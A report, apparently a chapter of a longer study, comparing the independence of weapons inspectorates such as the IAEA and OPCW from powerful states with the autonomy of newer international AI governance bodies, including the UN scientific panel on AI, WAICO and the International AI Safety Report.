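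The United States tried to stop Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, from serving a third term. It argued that heads of international organisations should serve only two, and it looked for someone to run against him. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had been reading transcripts of his intercepted phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for something to use against him. The United States found no rival willing to run and little support from other governments. It dropped its objection in June 2005, after ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and the IAEA's Board of Governors reappointed him by consensus. He and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

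In principle, the United States should have been able to stop Mohamed ElBaradei from winning a third term as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2005, because twelve of the 35 members of the agency's Board could have denied him the two-thirds majority he needed. It probably failed because the war had shown that he was right about Iraq, so the US campaign against him looked like punishment for telling the truth. Outsiders can't rule out that he also gave Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice some reassurance about his approach to Iran.

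His successor, Yukiya Amano, took a different attitude towards Washington. In a 2009 cable later published by WikiLeaks, the US mission in Vienna reported that Amano had described himself as firmly on the American side on every important strategic decision, including how to handle Iran. He may have been flattering a powerful member, and Iran had in fact hidden nuclear work. But a director who already agrees with the leading state is a typical case of anticipated control, and a government can avoid fighting a director by choosing a candidate who shares its views.

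### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. Iran then stopped cooperating. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* describes the inspectors' return that autumn to several facilities the strikes had missed, but Iran has kept them out of the damaged ones. It has also kept them out since the United States and Israel went to war with it again on 28 February 2026.

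The main uncertainty is the whereabouts of 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent purity, close to the 90 percent needed for a weapon. With further enrichment, it would be enough for about ten bombs. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of it is still at one site, but its inspectors can't go there to check. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the Board's vote. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

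Iran accuses the IAEA of helping to start the June 2025 war with Israel. That month, its foreign ministry spokesman told Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that he had "made the agency a partner to this unjust war of aggression", as quoted in TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. Iranian officials say that Western governments used Grossi's reporting to obtain the IAEA board's vote against Iran, and that Israel then used the vote as a pretext. They also accuse the IAEA of giving Israel the names of Iranian scientists whom Israel later killed. Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, which is sympathetic to Iran, records Grossi's denial, and Iran has not published proof.

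There is reason to doubt that the staff were simply doing what the United States wanted, though the timing of the vote makes the complaint understandable. The IAEA's own investigation, which began years before the war, found the unexplained traces. A majority of governments on the Board, not the inspectors, found Iran non-compliant. Days after the first attacks, Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran replied that he had said so too late. ElBaradei, by contrast, had contradicted Washington before the Iraq war began, when his words could still affect other governments' decisions.

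Grossi took a similar position when the second war began. President Trump had justified the attacks partly by the danger of an Iranian bomb. Two days later Grossi said that his inspectors saw no structured programme to build one, according to News' *IAEA chief sees no evidence of 'structured' Iran nuclear weapons plan* (2026). He added that other governments might have intelligence they had not shared with him. He also kept criticising Iran, warning that its large stockpile and the lack of access were "cause for serious concern", according to Deccan Chronicle's *No Evidence of Iran Building Nuclear Bomb, Says IAEA*.

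Grossi had a personal reason to avoid offending the United States. He was seeking to become UN secretary-general, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that post. This also gave him a reason to be careful with Russia and China. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* places him second in a preliminary poll and says that he suffers from a reputation for being close to Trump, which China reportedly dislikes. It is hard to tell whether such pressures changed the tone of his reports, but he still denied a central claim that the American president was making about an ongoing war.

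Inspectors' access to sites has suffered much more than their freedom to speak. In November 2026 Grossi proposed that inspectors return to Iran in "incremental steps", and reported that without access the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister refused to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over, and suggested that the real purpose of an inspection would be to measure how well American weapons had worked.

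His suspicion has some basis. A careful report on a bombed enrichment plant would show the attackers what they had missed, even if every inspector behaved perfectly. UNSCOM's history gives a state that expects another attack good reason to worry about this.

The Board has struggled to enforce its own finding. It postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which both have vetoes in the Council, voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), they also joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, so the same procedure can have very different results depending on how far the permanent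 members agree.

As the theory of divided members predicts, this disagreement has probably protected Grossi's freedom to speak, because no united group of governments could tell him what to say. But it also means his inspectors can't count on the Security Council to get them into Natanz.

### The states the IAEA hardly inspects

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all had to accept safeguards because they had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and it doesn't require them to accept any inspections. Each has signed a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it lists some civilian facilities and the IAEA may choose which of those to inspect. The state can remove a facility or its material from safeguards, and it can leave its weapons programme off the list.

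The United States made its offer in 1967 mainly to reassure industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. The offer was never meant to constrain the American arsenal. The IAEA also has little reason to spend much on such inspections, because safeguards exist to detect whether a country is secretly turning civilian material into bombs, and these five countries already have bombs.

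The IAEA's record offers only limited evidence about independence. Its inspectors have contradicted the United States about Iraq and Iran, but they have never had to report that the United States was hiding something on its own territory, so nobody knows whether they could. An AI inspectorate would face that test from the beginning.

The IAEA's work on nuclear safety comes a little closer to such a test, because it has annoyed nuclear-weapon states. In 2023 the agency concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima power plant met international safety standards, although China strongly opposed the release. Since September 2022 it has kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupy. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) counts more than 360 public reports on the situation there. In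 these reports, the IAEA has generally avoided saying which side fired on the plant. Its staff might hold back because they need Russia's permission to stay, but they also have limited means of tracing a drone.

### Inspecting American and Russian chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, has inspected both the United States and Russia closely. Its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans chemical weapons for all members and required any member with a stockpile to declare it, let inspectors verify it, and destroy it under their supervision. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction plants in both countries until Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

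So powerful states will sometimes accept detailed inspection of their own weapons, but the circumstances in this case were favourable. Although chemical weapons in general were highly salient, both governments had already decided to get rid of the ones that inspectors watched being destroyed, which were old, dangerous to store and of little military use. Each government also had a strong interest in seeing the other's stockpile disappear.

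The inspectors also went mostly where the two governments told them to go. The Convention lets any member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" at any site on another member's territory, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only with a three-quarters majority. No member has requested one. A member that did could turn out to be wrong or face a demand in return. The United States weakened the rule for itself in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take chemical samples out of the country.

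Inspectors can verify that a country has destroyed everything it declared without learning what it left out. A poisoning in 2018 showed how much this limit matters. Months after the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent on a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

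Enforcement against Russia and the United States was weak. Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying its weapons by more than five years, and the United States missed it by eleven. The other members asked for more detailed progress reports but imposed no penalty. This was probably sensible, since both countries were still destroying their weapons, but a small state might not have received the same patience.

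### The removal of José Bustani

In 2000, the OPCW's member states unanimously reappointed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Two years later the United States got him dismissed. It accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money, demoralising the staff and taking ill-judged initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors would then have gone to Iraq while the Bush administration was building a case for war. American officials denied that this was why they wanted him removed.

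The United States first asked the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to declare no confidence in José Bustani, the organisation's director-general, but failed to get the required two-thirds majority. It then called a special meeting of all members, which removed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so about a third of the OPCW's members were enough to remove a director-general whom almost all members had recently chosen to keep.

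The United States was responsible for 22 percent of the OPCW's dues, and the organisation was already short of money. Many governments that disliked the campaign may have decided that protecting one official wasn't worth losing the largest contributor.

Bustani challenged his dismissal at the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful because the stated reasons were extremely vague and he had not been given a fair procedure. It also said that the independence of international civil servants would be in danger if the governments that appointed them could remove them at will. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year and the United States had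 invaded Iraq.

The same US administration wanted both Bustani and ElBaradei gone, but it removed only Bustani. The voting rules suggested the opposite outcomes, since removing Bustani required two-thirds of the votes cast, while a little over a third of the IAEA's Board could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment. Publicity and timing probably mattered more. Few people had heard of Bustani or his organisation in 2002, whereas by 2005 ElBaradei was famous for having been right about Iraq. His fame may have protected him, because many people were watching and could guess why the United States opposed him.

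### Naming the attackers in Syria

For its first two decades, the OPCW could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no standing authority to say who. During Syria's civil war, the Security Council assigned a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

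Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. At a special meeting in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They also allowed other countries to ask for help identifying attackers on their own territory. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. The OPCW's new investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force and one to the Islamic State group.

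Russia cared intensely about this decision and lost, so a powerful state doesn't always get its way even on issues that matter greatly to it. But the vote also gave the United States, Britain and France what they wanted, and the OPCW might not have gained the power if the United States had sided with Russia. Syria and Russia rejected the findings as biased. Two former OPCW inspectors also alleged that managers had suppressed doubts about a 2018 attack on the town of Douma, and the dispute continued for years. The OPCW replied that the two men had not seen all the evidence, and after further work its investigators blamed Syria for the attack.

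The OPCW's findings didn't stop the Syrian government from hiding weapons. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any member, but any stronger penalty had to go through the Security Council. Access improved only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, because the new government wanted the inspectors to come, even though the rules had not changed. The old government had declared 26 sites. A UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others might have been involved and that the OPCW planned to visit them all, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

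The war in Ukraine could be a harder test. In November 2026 Britain asked members to support an OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks there, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Ukraine and Britain already blame Russian forces. If OPCW investigators publicly did the same, they would be accusing a permanent member of the Security Council of using chemical weapons in a current war. Russia would have trouble stopping them through the OPCW's committees, as it has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. Ukraine won a seat in the most recent of those votes, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

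### Unpaid dues

Both inspectorates depend mainly on compulsory dues, which should protect them when they displease a donor. This protection proved weak in 2026, because no one can force a large member to pay on time. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the IAEA's regular budget, and both have been paying late. Grossi warned in June that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Members can lose their votes only when they are more than two years behind, so a government can withhold money for a long time before it faces a penalty.

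The OPCW is in similar trouble. In November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that missing American payments were the main cause and that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, where inspectors had waited more than a decade for a government that would let them in.

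The American arrears don't look like punishment for particular findings, because the United States has also withheld money from the UN as a whole. According to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, the UN said in May that the United States owed it more than $4 billion. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) points out that the State Department itself credits two of the affected agencies with directly advancing American national security. A government can care a lot about nuclear and chemical weapons and still neglect the bodies that inspect them, particularly if it has its own intelligence agencies.

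The shortage can affect the inspectors' behaviour even if nobody intended it to. Grossi said in August that he didn't find the American decision to withhold UN money "illogical", although he added that paying dues was a legal obligation. He may have been sincere, but his agency is waiting for an American payment and he needs an American vote for his next job, so he has little incentive to say anything harsher.

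### Which kinds of autonomy survived

| Case | Reporting | Choosing targets | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–98 | Free, but the spying damaged trust in it | Very wide on paper, though Iraq obstructed visits | Left to the Security Council, then to American and British bombing |
| IAEA in Iraq, 2002–03 | Survived open American opposition | Wide, under the threat of invasion | None |
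| IAEA in Iran, 2025–26 | Survived pressure from both sides | Lost at the bombed sites | Referral to a divided Security Council |
| IAEA in the five nuclear-weapon states | Hardly tested | Limited to sites the state offers | None |
| OPCW in the United States and Russia | Free on declared stockpiles | Mostly limited to declared sites | No penalty for missed deadlines |
| OPCW in Syria | Expanded in 2018 despite Russia | Depended on the government in power | Suspension of voting rights |

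The inspectorates' autonomy to report survived better than their other kinds of autonomy, which the low-salience claim doesn't predict. Voting rules help explain this. The Director General of the IAEA doesn't need the Board's approval to say what inspectors have found, and a state that wants to silence him must persuade many other governments to help. Those governments often want reports they can believe, especially when they distrust the state that is complaining.

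A less flattering explanation, which probably goes too far, is that powerful states leave inspectors free to speak because their words change so little. The United States may have tolerated ElBaradei's report because it could invade Iraq anyway, just as it could bomb Iran after Grossi's statements. But Tierney argues that the reports lost the United States allies in Iraq, and American officials would hardly have read transcripts of ElBaradei's phone calls if they had thought him harmless. Bustani's dismissal also shows that the United States sometimes acted before a report existed. By his account, it was trying to prevent the inspections that might have produced one.

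Inspectors' freedom to choose targets depended mostly on whether the inspected state could refuse. They had the widest access in Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions and threat of attack, and in Syria after a friendly government took over. They had the least in the nuclear-weapon states, which wrote the rules. But a less powerful state can also refuse access if it is willing to bear the consequences. Iran, which is far weaker than the United States, has kept inspectors out of its most important sites for more than sixteen months.

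No inspectorate could enforce compliance on its own. Governments kept that power, usually through the Security Council, and when the Council was divided, the most powerful governments sometimes acted without it.

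## How much autonomy the existing international AI bodies have

The international bodies that deal with AI are free to report, but otherwise they have even less autonomy than the weapons inspectors. None of them can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or penalise a government.

The main international AI bodies are a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the UN, an organisation that China founded in Shanghai, a network of national testing institutes, an expert report hosted by Britain, and a dialogue between the United States and China. All of them date from 2023 or later, so their record is short.

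### How much states care about AI

The number of leaders who raise concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week is one measure of how much governments care about AI, separate from how they treat these bodies. It rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, or roughly 70 percent of the UN's membership. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) takes both figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. He was promoting an AI summit at the time and had a reason to pick a striking comparison, but a different way of counting would be unlikely to reverse such a large increase.

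Speeches commit leaders to little, though, and leaders can mean different things when they mention AI. Before the UN's new forum on AI first met in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many of the 135 leaders may therefore have cared more about getting access to AI than about having anyone oversee it.

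The actions of the United States and China are better evidence than their speeches of how important they consider AI. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by summer 2026. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the American company Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). China founded an international organisation for AI.

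AI was therefore highly salient to both countries while these bodies were forming. If the low-salience claim is right, the bodies should have had little freedom from the start.

### The UN's scientific panel and the vote against it

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it assesses existing research, and it publishes a report every year. Its forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments.

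More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a list of forty for the General Assembly to appoint. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

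The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition between countries. AP reports that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" the members were chosen, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

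The first objection seems exaggerated, because the panel can't regulate anything. But Barnett and Finnemore's argument about expertise partly supports the objection. If most governments learn from the panel which risks are serious, the panel will influence the rules they write.

It's hard to tell how much of the American opposition was about AI and how much was about the UN. Five weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies. But at the same meeting as the panel vote, the Assembly appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects the UN's own agencies, and nobody asked for a vote. The administration was evidently willing to take part in some UN oversight, at least oversight of the UN itself.

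The United States had few means of stopping the panel. It has no veto in the General Assembly, and it wasn't giving the panel any money that it could withdraw. It could have discouraged Americans from taking part, but two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members. Threatening to leave, which worked at the postal union, would achieve little because the panel can work without the US government as long as American researchers and companies keep publishing.

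### How the panel's independence came about

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be from them. The developing countries wanted more say over who was nominated and some channel for giving the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments could influence it.

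Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that left out the AI panel's working methods. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write these rules themselves.

The theory of divided members explains this fairly well, since disagreement among governments left the experts with a lot of discretion. Stone's prediction that states delegate less when they have deep conflicts also holds, because governments gave the panel a small task and hardly any authority.

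The main practical difference between the AI panel and the climate panel is that governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. They can weaken findings they dislike, but they can't easily dismiss a summary they have approved. Oweke describes no such approval for the AI panel's reports. The AI panel's experts can therefore write more freely, but governments can more easily ignore what they write.

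Governments were also wary of the UN's own officials. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes lobby governments to expand their mandates to the detriment of other agencies. Member states therefore wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to put its secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and looked instead to a working group drawn from many UN agencies. Yet Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is in that office, which has its own policy programme.

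If both accounts are right, this looks like a small case of slack, in which UN officials gained a role that governments had tried to deny them. The office also helped review candidates for the panel. A body can be quite independent of the United States and China and still depend on the bureaucracy that arranges its meetings and prepares its documents.

### Who pays the panel and where its evidence comes from

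The panel has support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose money comes from the technology industry. Each of the three countries has a national on the panel, and Germany has two, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Spain also helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting. None of this is evidence that the donors influence the panel's findings. The United States and China also have two members each, and neither is a donor.

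Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel hasn't documented its independence, though they say they have no evidence that anyone has captured it. The panel names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, whether the money came with conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. It also hasn't published declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency lists such interests in a searchable public database, while the climate panel's members declare theirs confidentially to a standing committee. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, so at least some of the criticism comes from people who wanted it to exist.

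Independence from companies may be harder to achieve than independence from states. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. AP names two Americans on the panel, both university professors, so those four presumably count as nationals of other countries. A panel's balance of nationalities is therefore a poor measure of the influence of an industry concentrated in one country.

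The panel also depends on companies for facts. Its mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no right to test models itself. The panel warned in its report that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are improving. Much of the evidence on the most capable models is public only because companies choose to publish it.

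### What the July 2026 report reveals

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

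China's delegate had told the General Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the panel. The report discusses the gap between countries that can shape AI and those that can't, but its main warning is about safeguards. Tanner and colleagues record that some specialists in one discussion thought the report had taken the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security. So the panel didn't simply follow China's request, although China may not have cared much about the order of topics.

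The report's main warning is also hard to reconcile with the American policy of developing AI as fast as possible, but this isn't strong evidence that the panel is willing to displease powerful states. The United States had already opposed the panel and had no funding to withhold from it, so the panel had little to lose. A finding against Germany, Japan or Spain would be stronger evidence.

The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. This was within their mandate, since the founding resolution had asked for reports that don't prescribe policy. The restraint could protect the panel's credibility, but a panel that was afraid of governments would behave in the same way. This makes it hard to judge the panel's independence from its restraint,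 a difficulty Weingast and Moran also found with American regulators.

It would be easier to distinguish between these explanations if the panel published more about how it works. The report says that no member endorses every point, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it smooths over the disagreements and doesn't explain how members settled them. They also ask why it devotes so much space to the most capable models and catastrophic risks, and suggest that this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. If they are right, the panel has used its freedom to follow its own priorities. Governments differ on whether this counts as slack.

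In February, Britain urged the panel to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. If a future report became milder after the panel gained a new donor, outsiders could use published drafts and meeting records to trace the change. Without those documents, they could only compare the finished reports.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The United Nations says the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

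States delegate almost no authority to the Dialogue, just as with a G7 summit, so it has little autonomy to measure. It matters mainly because its dates set the panel's deadlines. The panel published its preliminary report five days before the Geneva meeting, and its next annual report is due in time for the New York meeting. These deadlines make it hard for the panel to wait another six months for better data.

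The United States had criticised both the Dialogue and the panel in February. Tanner and colleagues say that it still took part in the Geneva meeting at working level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. It was also due to send a senior diplomat to a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, where Guterres's proposal for a risk framework with independent oversight was on the agenda but organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Attending such meetings lets the United States hear what others are planning without committing it to anything.

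The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York. The Dialogue will end after that session unless governments agree to renew it, so opponents would only have to prevent its renewal.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the signatories. By 12 August, China counted 38 founding states, though many have yet to ratify the agreement. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country had signed.

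China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's voting rules give that description some support. Anna Sytnik (Сытник) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, that each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 states joined and voted, 26 votes would pass a decision and 13 would block one. China has one vote and no veto, so it has less formal control over WAICO than the United States has over the World Bank.

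China's influence comes mostly from outside the voting rules. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the organisation held its first summit in Beijing. China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined, although this role is mainly clerical. More important, most members need what China can offer. At the opening ceremony of the Shanghai conference where WAICO began, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026). A delegate hoping for training places, models or computing power has good reason not to vote against the country that provides them.

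The agreement contains few safeguards against this kind of influence. Sytnik points out the following gaps:

- The organisation can take voluntary money from states, companies and individuals if the council approves, but there is no limit on one donor's share and no public register of donations.
- The choice of council chair and the make-up of the secretariat must take account of different regions, but there is no fixed rotation.
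- WAICO plans to help coordinate technical standards for AI, but it has no permanent independent body of scientific experts.
- Members settle disputes by consultation, and nobody can force a dispute into arbitration.

Sytnik asks whether WAICO will turn developing countries' majority into technological strength or only widen China's influence. She belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, which includes Russia and China, so she is unlikely to be a hostile critic.

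This arrangement closely resembles Stone's bargain between strong and weak states, which implies that WAICO's staff could have real freedom wherever China doesn't mind the result. They could probably choose which courses to run or which neglected languages to support without asking Beijing. At the first summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A general ethics department would be a weak test of WAICO's independence, much weaker than a department that investigated how a member government used AI on its own citizens.

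China has one strong reason to restrain itself. It wants other countries to see WAICO as a world organisation, and if WAICO looked like a branch of the Chinese government, it would attract fewer members and its standards would get little trust. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join in November 2026, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The credibility argument from Hawkins and colleagues implies that China would therefore leave WAICO's staff some autonomy. But China can also attract members by being generous, and countries that join for training places may not care much who runs the secretariat.

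Smaller members would have more leverage if they could turn to a rival power. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then became a founding member of WAICO, whose agreement allows membership in both. The United States has drafted a warning that countries joining the competing Chinese system could be expelled from its own coalition, but it hasn't adopted this as a rule. If it does, WAICO members will have less leverage and depend more on China.

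China would probably tolerate an independent WAICO as long as it mostly trains people and runs joint projects. Conflict is more likely over standards, because they can help or hurt Chinese companies. Useful evidence of WAICO's independence would include the share of its budget that China pays, the number of Chinese nationals in senior posts, and above all whether it ever adopts a rule that major Chinese developers oppose.

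### The network of national institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods and run tests together. The founders included the United States and Britain but not China. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute as coordinator.

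The network dropped the word "safety" from its name after both leading members had done so at home. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network's change might be a small sign of how a leading member's preferences spread through a body it has no formal power to command. It could equally mean that several governments changed their minds together.

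The network has better access to models than any UN body, but this access belongs to its members. The American centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements give the network no right to see anything. Its members are part of their governments, and each can decide what to share with the others.

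The International AI Safety Report is more independent in its design. Governments asked for it at Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs it. Britain's institute provides the secretariat, and more than thirty countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but the experts who write the report decide what it contains. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition, although it had supported the first. The second edition was still published, because American support added to the report's prestige but wasn't needed to produce it.

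A single government hosts the report, which is a weakness. Britain has no veto over the text, but a new British government could stop paying for the staff. Treating the report and the UN panel's as two independent opinions is also a problem. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion where specialists noticed that the two raise similar issues, including risks to jobs and biological security. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much of the same published research, so some agreement is to be expected.

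### The talks between the United States and China

In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the American side called it a "super intelligence" dialogue, and that the two governments had also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Business Times interprets the talks as a practical attempt to limit the dangers of the two countries' technological rivalry.

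The arrangement has no secretariat, so there is no separate body whose independence anyone could assess. If an AI system developed in one country caused serious damage in the other, officials from the two countries would talk directly. Each side would decide how much to reveal, and no third party could determine which account was true.

This fits the low-salience claim. On the question that probably matters most to both countries, they kept the work to themselves rather than creating an international body and then restricting it. Any study that counts only existing organisations will leave out subjects that powerful states never delegated, and will therefore make independence look more common than it is.

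### The existing bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Access to AI models | Publication | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund | The panel, within its mandate and the UN's timetable | No right of access; relies on existing research | Publishes without government approval | None |
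| Global Dialogue | Governments send delegates | Governments, through the UN | Co-chairs and UN members | None | Discussion, not findings | None |
| WAICO | Member states, with attention to regional balance | Annual dues, voluntary gifts and project income | Council, with one vote per member | Whatever members choose to share | No independent expert body | Coordinates standards, training and projects |
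| Network of institutes | Each government sends its own institute | Each government | Members jointly | Through members' own agreements with companies | Members decide together | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Britain provides the secretariat | Chair and writers | No right of access; relies on existing research | Writers control the content | None |
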